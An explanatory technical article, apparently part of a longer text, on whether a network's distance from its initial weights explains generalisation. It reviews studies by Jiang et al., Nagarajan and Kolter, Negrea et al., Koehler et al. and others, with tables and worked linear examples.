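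To test their explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which perfectly accurate output distribution for the digit task had the smallest KL divergence from the original. Supervised fine-tuning on labels from this distribution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They also proved that, for an idealised set of models and rewards of 0 or 1, reinforcement learning reaches the fully successful solution closest to the original in KL divergence. This resembles the earlier result that gradient descent on linear models finds the exact fit nearest to w0, but here the distance is between outputs instead of weights.

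*TMS* (2026) proves a related bound. If scores range from 0 to 1, fine-tuning can change the average score on an old task by at most the average of √(2KL) over that task's prompts, so a KL divergence of 0.02 on every prompt limits the change to 0.2. Shenfeld and colleagues instead measured the divergence on the new task's prompts. A model can change little on those prompts and a lot on others, so their finding remains empirical.

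Later tests of the link between KL divergence and forgetting have given mixed results. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across several models, methods and datasets. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), safety and helpfulness scores fell as models moved further from their original outputs while learning mathematics, but larger models lost less. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though it had only six results for each combination of model and task.

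## Does distance predict the gap across thousands of networks?

Most of the experiments so far changed one thing at a time, such as the width or the share of wrong labels. If networks generalise because they stay close to initialisation, the distance r should also be smaller in whichever of two networks generalises better when they differ in learning rate, depth or other settings. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested this on thousands of image classifiers, but found that networks that had moved further tended to have a smaller generalisation gap.

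### How the study compared networks

Jiang and colleagues trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of seven settings with three values each (3⁷). The settings were width, depth, batch size, learning rate, weight decay, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and dropout, which switches off a random share of units at each training step.

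Training stopped when the cross-entropy reached 0.01. With a fixed number of steps, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted much of the gap.

To score a measure such as r, they used Kendall's rank correlation. Take every pair of networks and check whether the one with the larger r also has the larger gap. Then

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

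A perfect measure scores 1, a useless one about 0, and one that always gets the order backwards −1.

A measure can score well on τ just by tracking one influential setting. In this collection, a measure that ranked networks perfectly by depth and otherwise guessed would score 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore added an averaged score. For each setting, they calculated τ within each group of three networks that differed only in that setting, then averaged over all combinations of the other settings. They then averaged the results for the seven settings. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this version.

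### Distance had the wrong sign

The table compares r with two norms measured from zero, the weight norm and a path norm, and with the best measure of sharpness. The sharpness measure is based on how much the weights can change, relative to their size, before the training error exceeds 10%.

| Setting that varies | Distance r | Weight norm | Path norm | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | −0.833 | −0.516 | 0.270 | 0.148 |
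| Learning rate | −0.718 | 0.174 | 0.049 | 0.762 |
| Weight decay | −0.669 | 0.124 | 0.338 | 0.741 |
| Batch size | −0.317 | 0.236 | 0.252 | 0.570 |
| Optimiser | −0.214 | 0.187 | 0.153 | 0.297 |
| Width | −0.166 | −0.170 | 0.178 | 0.269 |
| Depth | 0.526 | 0.330 | 0.934 | 0.824 |
| Averaged score | −0.341 | 0.052 | 0.311 | 0.516 |
| All pairs (τ) | −0.263 | 0.073 | 0.373 | 0.484 |

A τ of −0.263 means that r ranked only about 37% of pairs correctly, below the 50% expected by chance. Depth was the only setting for which a larger r went with a larger gap.

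The correlation was still negative among the networks trained without weight decay, so it isn't due only to weight decay pulling the weights away from w0. Five repetitions of the whole experiment gave almost the same averages.

On SVHN, the house-number dataset, the averaged score was again negative, at −0.220, but τ over all pairs was positive, at 0.177. Deeper networks had smaller gaps and usually shorter distances, and this effect was strong enough to outweigh those of the other settings. The sign of the overall correlation therefore depends on which settings account for most of the differences between the networks.

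The result for width is weak evidence either way, because width hardly affected the gap. Even a ranking based on the true gap, with random noise of two percentage points added, scored only 0.360 for width. The number of weights scored −0.171, almost the same as r, as we would expect if r nearly always grew with width in these networks. That would differ from what Nagarajan and Kolter found in fully connected networks, but the distances are not strictly comparable. These networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output, and Jiang and colleagues folded that rescaling into the weights before measuring the distance.

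Measures derived from bounds also did worse when they used w0. A PAC-Bayes measure that combined flatness with the distance from w0 had a τ of 0.064. Replacing that distance with the norm measured from zero raised τ to 0.293, and flatness alone gave 0.303. Dziugaite and Roy had found that centring the prior on w0 gave much lower bounds. Both results can hold because a better centre can lower the bound for every network while the remaining differences in r still rank the networks badly.

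### Why moving further can go with a smaller gap

Higher learning rates, more dropout, more weight decay and smaller batches usually reduced the gap in this study. Since r correlated negatively with the gap for each of these settings, they must usually have increased r too. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the randomness dropout adds to training may partly explain the larger norms. Random steps add distance even when they do not help to fit the labels. For example, 10,000 steps of length 0.01 in unrelated directions end about 1 away from the start.

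Wrong labels increase r for a different reason, since fitting them requires more movement. Some invented numbers show how both patterns can hold:

| | r, true labels | Gap, true labels | r, noisy labels | Gap, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 10 | 20 points | 15 | 50 points |
| High learning rate | 20 | 15 points | 30 | 45 points |

Of the two networks trained at the same learning rate, the one with the larger r has the larger gap, but of the two trained on the same labels, the one with the larger r has the smaller gap. r would therefore appear to predict the gap well in a study that varied only the labels, and in the wrong direction in a study that varied only the learning rate.

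These results are consistent with the generalisation bounds, which set an upper limit on the gap. A network with a higher limit can still have a smaller gap. But the results rule out a shorter distance as the reason high learning rates and dropout helped in these experiments.

They do not show that moving further improves generalisation, either. A learning rate can change both r and the gap without either affecting the other. Varying one setting at a time does not solve this, because that setting may still cause both changes. Jiang and colleagues tried to get closer to cause by measuring how much knowing which of two networks has the larger r reduces uncertainty about which has the larger gap, when up to two of the settings are already known. In the least favourable case, r removed 1.3% of the uncertainty, compared with 5.4% for the best sharpness measure.

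Experiments that deliberately restrict r give more direct evidence. Hu and colleagues' distance penalties helped with noisy labels, and L2-SP helped when fine-tuning on small datasets. So limiting distance can improve generalisation, even though r is a poor guide to which of two networks trained from scratch on clean labels will do better. Jiang and colleagues point out that penalties are an imperfect test, because a penalty can make training harder and may have no effect if the training algorithm already limits the same quantity.

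*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler model to show how a norm can predict error without causing it. A support vector machine separates two classes with the shortest weight vector w that gives every training example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. A valid error bound grows with the length of w, and a short w indicates that the classes are far apart. Yet multiplying w by 10 after training lengthens w without changing any prediction. The data and the algorithm determine the length of w, so it is informative about error only as long as nobody changes it independently.

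### Worst cases instead of averages

Dziugaite and colleagues also object to averaging, because a measure that is right in nine comparisons out of ten and always wrong in the tenth has a good average but fails as a general explanation. They therefore judged each measure by its worst case.

They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different widths, depths, learning rates and training set sizes. Each comparison was between two combinations of settings that differed in one respect. They trained ten networks with each combination, which gave 100 pairs to compare. They then counted how often each measure wrongly predicted whether the gap would grow or shrink. Each of the 24 measures they tested was wrong for all the pairs in at least one comparison.

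They left out comparisons where the difference in the gap was too small to distinguish from random variation between runs. Only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons between different widths remained. This makes the width correlations of Jiang and colleagues, who did not filter out such noise, even harder to interpret.

The two studies also disagree about the learning rate. Dziugaite and colleagues found that norm-based measures predicted its effect better than the others did, whereas r predicted it very badly in the earlier study. They note that most of the earlier networks used dropout and theirs did not, and that such differences can lead to different conclusions.

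### Small changes to training can transform a measure

Some changes to training have little effect on test error but a large effect on the measure that is supposed to explain it. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* calls such measures fragile and gives several examples involving r. Its distance measure is r/√n, which it plots against the number of training examples:

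| Network and dataset | Training | Shape of the r/√n curve |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Adam, learning rate 0.001 | Flat, then a sudden drop |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Adam, learning rate 0.01 | Smooth decline |
| DenseNet-121, FashionMNIST | Adam, learning rate 0.01 | Decline, then a rise |
| DenseNet-121, FashionMNIST | SGD with momentum, learning rate 0.01 | Steady decline |

Within each pair, the accuracy curves were similar. The optimiser also affected r after training accuracy reached 100%. In a ResNet-50 trained on FashionMNIST, r kept rising with Adam but stayed level with SGD, though the two optimisers gave similar error on new data.

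The path norm did better than r and the weight norm in the study by Jiang and colleagues, but it was no more stable. For ResNet-50 on small FashionMNIST training sets, it was around 100,000 with SGD and around 0.1 with Adam at the same learning rate.

*Position* also proves that r can grow without changing the network's predictions. In some networks with normalisation layers, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every output unchanged. For these networks, the paper constructs two training schedules that produce identical functions at every step, while the weights in one grow exponentially relative to the other. If the ratio grows by 0.01% per step, the weights are about 150 times as large after 50,000 steps. Their distance from w0 is also far larger, although both networks perform equally well.

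One objection is that a measure ought to respond to the optimiser, because different optimisers can find solutions that generalise differently. The paper accepts this, and criticises a measure only for changing a lot when the test error stays nearly the same. Stability alone is not enough, because the number of weights stays the same under all these changes, and the random-label experiment showed that it cannot explain the gap.

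### Resetting layers to their initial weights

A single value of r for the whole network also doesn't show which changes mattered. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tested which layers' changes mattered by training a network, resetting one layer to its initial weights, and measuring the error without further training.

In a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 256 units, trained on MNIST, resetting the first layer to its initial weights ruined the predictions, but resetting any other layer did little harm. Giving any layer new random weights from the same distribution reduced accuracy to chance. The particular values in w0 therefore mattered, presumably because the other layers had adapted to them during training.

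The distance a layer had moved did not clearly predict whether the network could do without that layer's changes. This was true of both the Euclidean distance, adjusted for the number of weights, and the largest change in any single weight.

They also tested residual networks, which consist of blocks that add their output to their input. The table shows test error in per cent after resetting one block at a time, averaged over all blocks except the first in each stage. The last two columns show the error after training the network with all of these blocks either frozen at w0 or removed.

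| Network | Normal | One block reset | Blocks frozen | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

On CIFAR-10, removing the blocks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so their resistance to resetting may mean only that they were unnecessary for the task. On ImageNet, the frozen blocks of ResNet-152 were clearly useful, since the network's accuracy was almost six percentage points higher with them than without.

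These results suggest that the effective number of trained weights is smaller than the total, but resetting one layer at a time exaggerates the difference. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the apparently unimportant layers of ResNet-152 together on CIFAR-10, the network performed badly. With a better choice of layers, they could reset about half of them at once.

### Weighting distance by how much of it was needed

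Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, turned the resetting experiment into a measure. They move one layer along the straight line from its trained weights towards its initial ones, keeping the other layers fixed, and add Gaussian noise. If layer i moved a distance rᵢ in training, its criticality is the smallest value of

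α² rᵢ² / σ²

for which the average training error stays below a chosen limit. Here α is the fraction of the movement that remains and σ is the size of the noise. The criticality of the network is the sum over its layers.

Suppose one layer moved a distance of 10 but needs only a tenth of that movement, and another moved 5 and needs all of it. If both tolerate noise of 0.1, their criticalities are 100 and 2,500, so the layer that moved twice as far counts for only 1/25 as much.

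Chatterji and colleagues compared nine architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Criticality had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the generalisation gap on both datasets. Squared distance had correlations of 0.38 and 0.33, whereas Jiang and colleagues found negative ones. But the two fully connected networks had the largest distances and by far the largest gaps. Among the seven convolutional networks, distance ranks 10 of the 21 pairs correctly on each dataset, which is no better than guessing. Criticality ranks 14 correctly, which is modestly better, but the sample is very small.

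Their theoretical support is a PAC-Bayes bound for a network moved partway back to w0, with noise added. To apply it to the trained network, they assume that moving back and adding noise does not reduce the test error. The bound also requires all layers to move back together, whereas the experimental measure tests each layer separately. The joint resetting experiment shows that this difference can matter.

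Jin, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *How does Weight Correlation Affect the Generalisation Ability of Deep Neural Networks?*, add a term to the distance that grows when the units in a layer have similar weights. They report that the combined measure ranked a set of networks by generalisation better than several existing measures did. The term arises because they chose to give similar units correlated noise. PAC-Bayes theory allows any choice of noise, so the theorem does not establish that similar weights make a network generalise worse.

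## More training data increases the distance

Networks usually make fewer errors on new data when they train on more examples, so a bound that explains generalisation should fall as the number of training examples, n, grows. The experiments on width had already shown that the distance r grows with n. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether this growth is large enough to stop the bounds from falling. On MNIST, the bounds rose while the test error fell. They then constructed problems in which every bound based on uniform convergence fails, even though the trained classifiers generalise well.

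### Bounds that rise as the test error falls

In their main experiment, Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected networks with five layers and a width of 1,024, using a batch size of 1, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as n^−0.43. The distance r grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. As a result, the margin bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues grew as n^0.68. With 16 times as many examples, the test error falls by a factor of 3.3 and the bounds rise by a factor of 6.6.

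Most of this rise comes from the spectral norms, which the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues multiplies together. If each of five norms grows by 74%, their product grows 16-fold. If the norms stayed constant, the bound would change in proportion to r/√n, or about n^−0.1, so 16 times the data would lower it by only about a quarter, while the test error falls by 70%. A bound based on the number of weights is vacuous for these networks, but it does fall as 1/√n.

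How badly the bounds behave depends on the network and the training settings:

| Setting | Test error | Bounds | Effect of 16 times the data on the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size 1, width 128 | Not reported | n^0.94 | Multiplied by 13.5 |
| Batch size 1, width 1,024 | n^−0.43 | n^0.68 | Multiplied by 6.6 |
| Batch size 1, width 2,000 | Not reported | n^0.79 | Multiplied by 8.9 |
| One hidden layer, width 50,000 | n^−0.35 | n^−0.07 | Multiplied by 0.83 |
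| Batch size 32 | n^−0.44 | n^−0.23 | Multiplied by 0.53 |

Larger batches improve the bounds, but even with a batch size of 32, the bounds fall only about half as fast as the error on a logarithmic scale as the training set grows. When Nagarajan and Kolter fixed the training set at 16,384 examples and reduced the batch size, the bounds rose by about two orders of magnitude while the test error fell slightly. They suggest that small batches make the weight updates noisier, which increases the distance from initialisation. Jiang and colleagues found the same mismatch between bounds and test error when batch size varied in their much larger collection of networks.

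The distance r still grew as n^0.35 with squared error, so the growth is not specific to the cross-entropy loss. Raising the margin γ in the bound to the median training margin slowed the bound's growth to n^0.48, but half the training examples then count as errors.

A few unusual digits that are hard to fit might also explain the growth, since a larger sample contains more of them. In a blog post, Kolter's research group, Locus Lab, tests this explanation on artificial data spread evenly over two spheres, where no example is more unusual than another. The bounds still rose with n, and they also kept rising when the group extended MNIST to 16 times its size with generated digits.

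### Two runs from the same starting point

Some of the distance may come from movement that every training run shares. A bound centred on w̄, the average endpoint of training, would leave that movement out. To check this, Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks from the same w0 on two independent samples and measured the distance between the trained weights. This distance also grew with n, at a rate similar to that of r.

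The average squared distance between two such runs is twice their average squared distance from w̄. Moving the centre of the ball from w0 to w̄ would therefore make the ball smaller, but it would still grow with n. Even two runs on the same examples in different orders ended further apart when n was larger.

Every network on the straight line between the final weights of two training runs had about the same test error as the two trained networks. The runs had reached the same broad region of good solutions, and training on more data moved them further apart within it. Much of the added distance therefore seems to lie in directions that hardly affect test error.

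### A linear classifier that memorises noise

A linear example shows how training can add distance of this kind. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has a short signal part 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and a long noise part z. The noise is independent of the label and has D independent normal entries with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32.

The weights start at zero. For each training example, the algorithm takes one gradient step of size 1 to raise the output for the correct label, which adds y times the input to the weights. After all n examples, the signal weights and noise weights are

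w₁ = 2nu and w₂ = Σ yᵢzᵢ

The output is the dot product of the weights and the input, and its sign is the prediction. The signal contributes 2nu · 2u = 4n‖u‖² = 4 to the output times the correct label on every input, whether or not it was in the training set.

The noise contributes very different amounts. On a training example, w₂ contains that example's own noise vector, whose dot product with itself is about 32. The other n − 1 noise vectors point in unrelated directions and add a random amount with a standard deviation of about 32√(n/D). On a new input, only this random amount is present. With n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, it is about 1:

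| Input | Signal | Noise | Output times the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 ± 1 | About 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0 ± 1 | About 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 ± 1 | About −28 |

The classifier gets every training example right and about 99.996% of new ones. It gets every training example wrong if we replace z with −z.

The signal weights have length 2√n and the noise weights about √(32n), so r is about 6√n. It grows with n even though all the labels are correct, because each new example adds a noise vector in a new direction. This growth makes the standard bound for linear models useless at any sample size. The Rademacher complexity is at most r times the input length divided by √n, which is about 6 × 5.7 = 34, and multiplying by 2/γ, with a margin of 36, gives about 1.9.

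The ball around w0 is too large to exclude classifiers that fail to generalise. Setting the signal weights to zero gives one such classifier at distance 5.7√n, which is inside the ball. It still gets every training example right, with an output of about 32, but does no better than guessing on new ones.

The example is unrealistic in that, with D fixed, more data increases the test error. At n = 10,000, the random noise has a standard deviation of 3.2 and the test error reaches about 11%. Nagarajan and Kolter regard this as a side effect of making the signal so easy to learn. If the classifier had to estimate a less obvious signal from the data, the error in that estimate would fall as n grew and, for large enough D, would outweigh the effect of the noise.

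### Why a smaller set of functions does not help

Nagarajan and Kolter proved that uniform convergence fails even when the ball is replaced by the smallest set that could give a valid bound. This set contains only the classifiers that training produces, which is essentially what effective capacity was meant to capture. Uniform convergence fails for this set even though every classifier in it can have a tiny test error.

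The proof uses the reversed noise. Let S be a training sample and S′ the same sample with every noise vector reversed. A normal distribution is symmetric, so S′ is exactly as likely to occur as S. Uniform convergence may ignore a share δ of unlucky samples, but it has to use the same list of ignored samples for every classifier. Four things then hold together with probability at least 1 − 4δ:

- S is not on the ignored list.
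- S′ is not on it either.
- The classifier trained on S has a small test error, ε.
- That classifier gets every example in S′ wrong.

If δ is below 1/4, at least one such S exists. The guarantee must then cover the classifier trained on S when it is tested on S′. Its error there is 1 and its true error is ε, so the bound on the difference must be at least 1 − ε. Excluding S′ would solve the problem only for this classifier, because each classifier has its own bad sample, and together these make up far more than the share δ of samples that the guarantee may exclude.

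The argument relies on the bound being two-sided, meaning that it limits the gap between training and test error in both directions. In the bad case, the error on the sample is much higher than the true error, the opposite of overfitting. A one-sided bound, which limits only how far test error can exceed training error, could be small for the set of trained classifiers. Locus Lab accepts this but points out that all existing tools give two-sided bounds.

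The theorem behind PAC-Bayes bounds is two-sided, although the bounds look one-sided. It limits a divergence between the noisy network's training and test errors, which is small only if the two errors are close. Nagarajan and Kolter study one standard way of turning such a bound into a guarantee for the single trained classifier. They prove that in the linear example the resulting bound is at least about 0.22, however small the real error. This does not affect bounds for the noisy network itself, such as those of Dziugaite and Roy.

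### Two spheres and a ReLU network

Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether ordinary training produces the same effect, using a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units. The data had 1,000 dimensions, with one class spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and the other over a sphere of radius 1.1. They trained in batches of 64 and used the same stopping rule as on MNIST. As n rose from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

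They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and switched its label to match. The new sample is as likely as the original, because each class is distributed uniformly over its sphere. Even when trained on more than 60,000 points, the network misclassified every point in the new sample, although it had not been trained to do so.

Two-dimensional slices through the data show why. Around each training point, the boundary between the classes bulges far enough to include the nearest point on the other sphere, which is 0.1 away. Two random points on the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions are about 1.4 apart, so a new point almost never lands in one of these bulges. Around random test points, the boundary mostly runs between the spheres, where it should.

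Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny irregularities around the training data. These irregularities barely affect the test error, but they increase the distance from w0 and make uniform convergence fail. Compressing a network or adding noise to its weights may remove them, which could explain why the best bounds apply to networks modified in these ways.

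The result of the sphere experiment depends on its settings. With an outer radius of 2, the network classified both the test points and the moved points perfectly, so the proof no longer applies. Locus Lab expects the same if training stops early enough or the sample is large enough for a given network. The group argues informally that bulges would still exist between widely separated spheres, and that practical bounds would still count them because those bounds rely on so few assumptions about where the data lies. The experiment shows that uniform convergence can fail to explain generalisation after ordinary training, but not that this happens on MNIST or photographs.

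### Applying uniform convergence to a substitute

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the counterexamples but argue that uniform convergence can still do part of the work. They compare the learned predictor h with a substitute q that depends less on the details of the training sample. The gap of h then splits into three parts:

gap of h = (test error of h − test error of q) + (gap of q) + (training error of q − training error of h)

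Only the middle part needs uniform convergence, and it needs it only for the possible substitutes.

The first application is to linear regression with noisy labels and more input features than examples. The learned predictor is the exact fit whose weights have the smallest norm, which is what gradient descent from zero finds. For any set that contains this predictor with probability above 2/3, a uniform bound on the gap between training and test error cannot converge to 1.5 times the variance of the label noise or less. Yet the predictor's test error can approach that variance, the lowest error possible. The substitute is the smallest-norm exact fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from their labels. It cannot be computed in practice, but uniform convergence holds for it under known conditions on the inputs. A separate calculation then bounds how much the label noise harms the real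 predictor.

Another example is modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's. Suppose the inputs are strings of 200 bits, and the learned classifier is wrong only on the strings made by flipping every bit of one of its 1,000 training inputs. Its test error is practically zero, but uniform convergence fails because the flipped training set was just as likely to be drawn. The substitute discards the first k bits of each training input and draws new ones at random for every prediction, which spreads each error over 2ᵏ possible strings. With k = 20, the formula of Negrea and colleagues limits the original classifier's average gap to about 0.02.

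Forgetting a tenth of each input is therefore enough here. But the method needs a good substitute and a proof that the substitute performs about as well as the original, and Negrea and colleagues supply these only for their two examples. Distance also has no particular role in the method.

### Considering only exact fits

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, defend norms more directly. They require training and test error to be close only for functions that fit the training sample exactly. This restriction removes the bad case in the counterexamples, because a classifier that gets all of S′ wrong does not fit S′. Learning theorists have long used the same restriction for problems without noise.

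For linear regression with normally distributed inputs, they prove that every exact fit of length at most B satisfies

test error ≤ (1 + a small term) · B² · E‖x‖² / n

where the error is the squared error and E‖x‖² is the average squared length of an input. If the weights start at zero, B is a limit on the distance r.

This bound can fall even while the distance grows. Let σ² be the variance of the label noise and w* the true weights. When the inputs have enough directions of low variance to absorb the noise, the shortest exact fit has length at most about

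‖w*‖ + σ√(n/E‖x‖²)

Suppose σ² = 0.5, ‖w*‖ = 1 and E‖x‖² = 100. Ignoring the small terms, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises this length from 3.2 to 23.4 but lowers the bound on the error from 1.05 to 0.55, where the lowest possible error is 0.5. Growth in r is therefore acceptable as long as the bound has the right form and r grows no faster than the noise requires.

The bound also has to be very tight. Older bounds of the same general form include large constants and logarithms, which make them too loose to show the result. Koehler and colleagues note that if the ball is wider than necessary by a factor α, the bound should approach α²σ² instead of σ², so a ball 10% too wide gives a bound 21% too high.

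The linear classifier that memorises noise is just as sensitive. Its weight vector is the shortest that produces its outputs on the training data. If we drop the signal weights and enlarge the noise weights by an eighth, the training outputs stay almost the same and the weight vector is only 6% longer, but the classifier performs at chance on new inputs. A theorem about distance could distinguish these two classifiers only if it were accurate to within a few per cent.

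Koehler and colleagues extend their result to other norms, including the sum of the absolute weights, which favours solutions with many weights at exactly zero. They prove that the solution with the smallest such sum, among those that fit the training data exactly, can also approach the lowest possible error. In their example, however, the number of inputs has to grow faster than exponentially with the number of examples, n. For 100 examples, eⁿ is about 10^43. They leave open whether the approach works for inputs that are not normally distributed, and describe extending it to deep networks as a challenge.

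### Penalties and other tools

Nagarajan and Kolter note that their results concern gradient descent without an explicit penalty, and that uniform convergence may still work when training includes one, such as weight decay. It might therefore still explain generalisation in fine-tuning methods that deliberately limit r. This does not settle the original puzzle, which concerns networks trained without a penalty.

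In later work, Nagarajan left open whether to modify uniform convergence or replace it with new tools, and introduced a way to estimate generalisation from unlabelled data without measuring complexity. Another possible tool is stability under the removal of one training example, which Fu and colleagues used to analyse sparse fine-tuning. It avoids the problem of the bad samples because it concerns only the classifier trained on the given sample.

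The linear classifier is stable in this sense. Removing one of its 1,000 examples typically changes the output on a new input, which is about 4, by about 0.03. On the removed example itself, the output falls from about 36 to about 4, which is still correct. But the weights move by about 5.7, the length of that example's noise vector. Locus Lab considers stability promising but warns that bounds based on it are hard to derive for deep networks.
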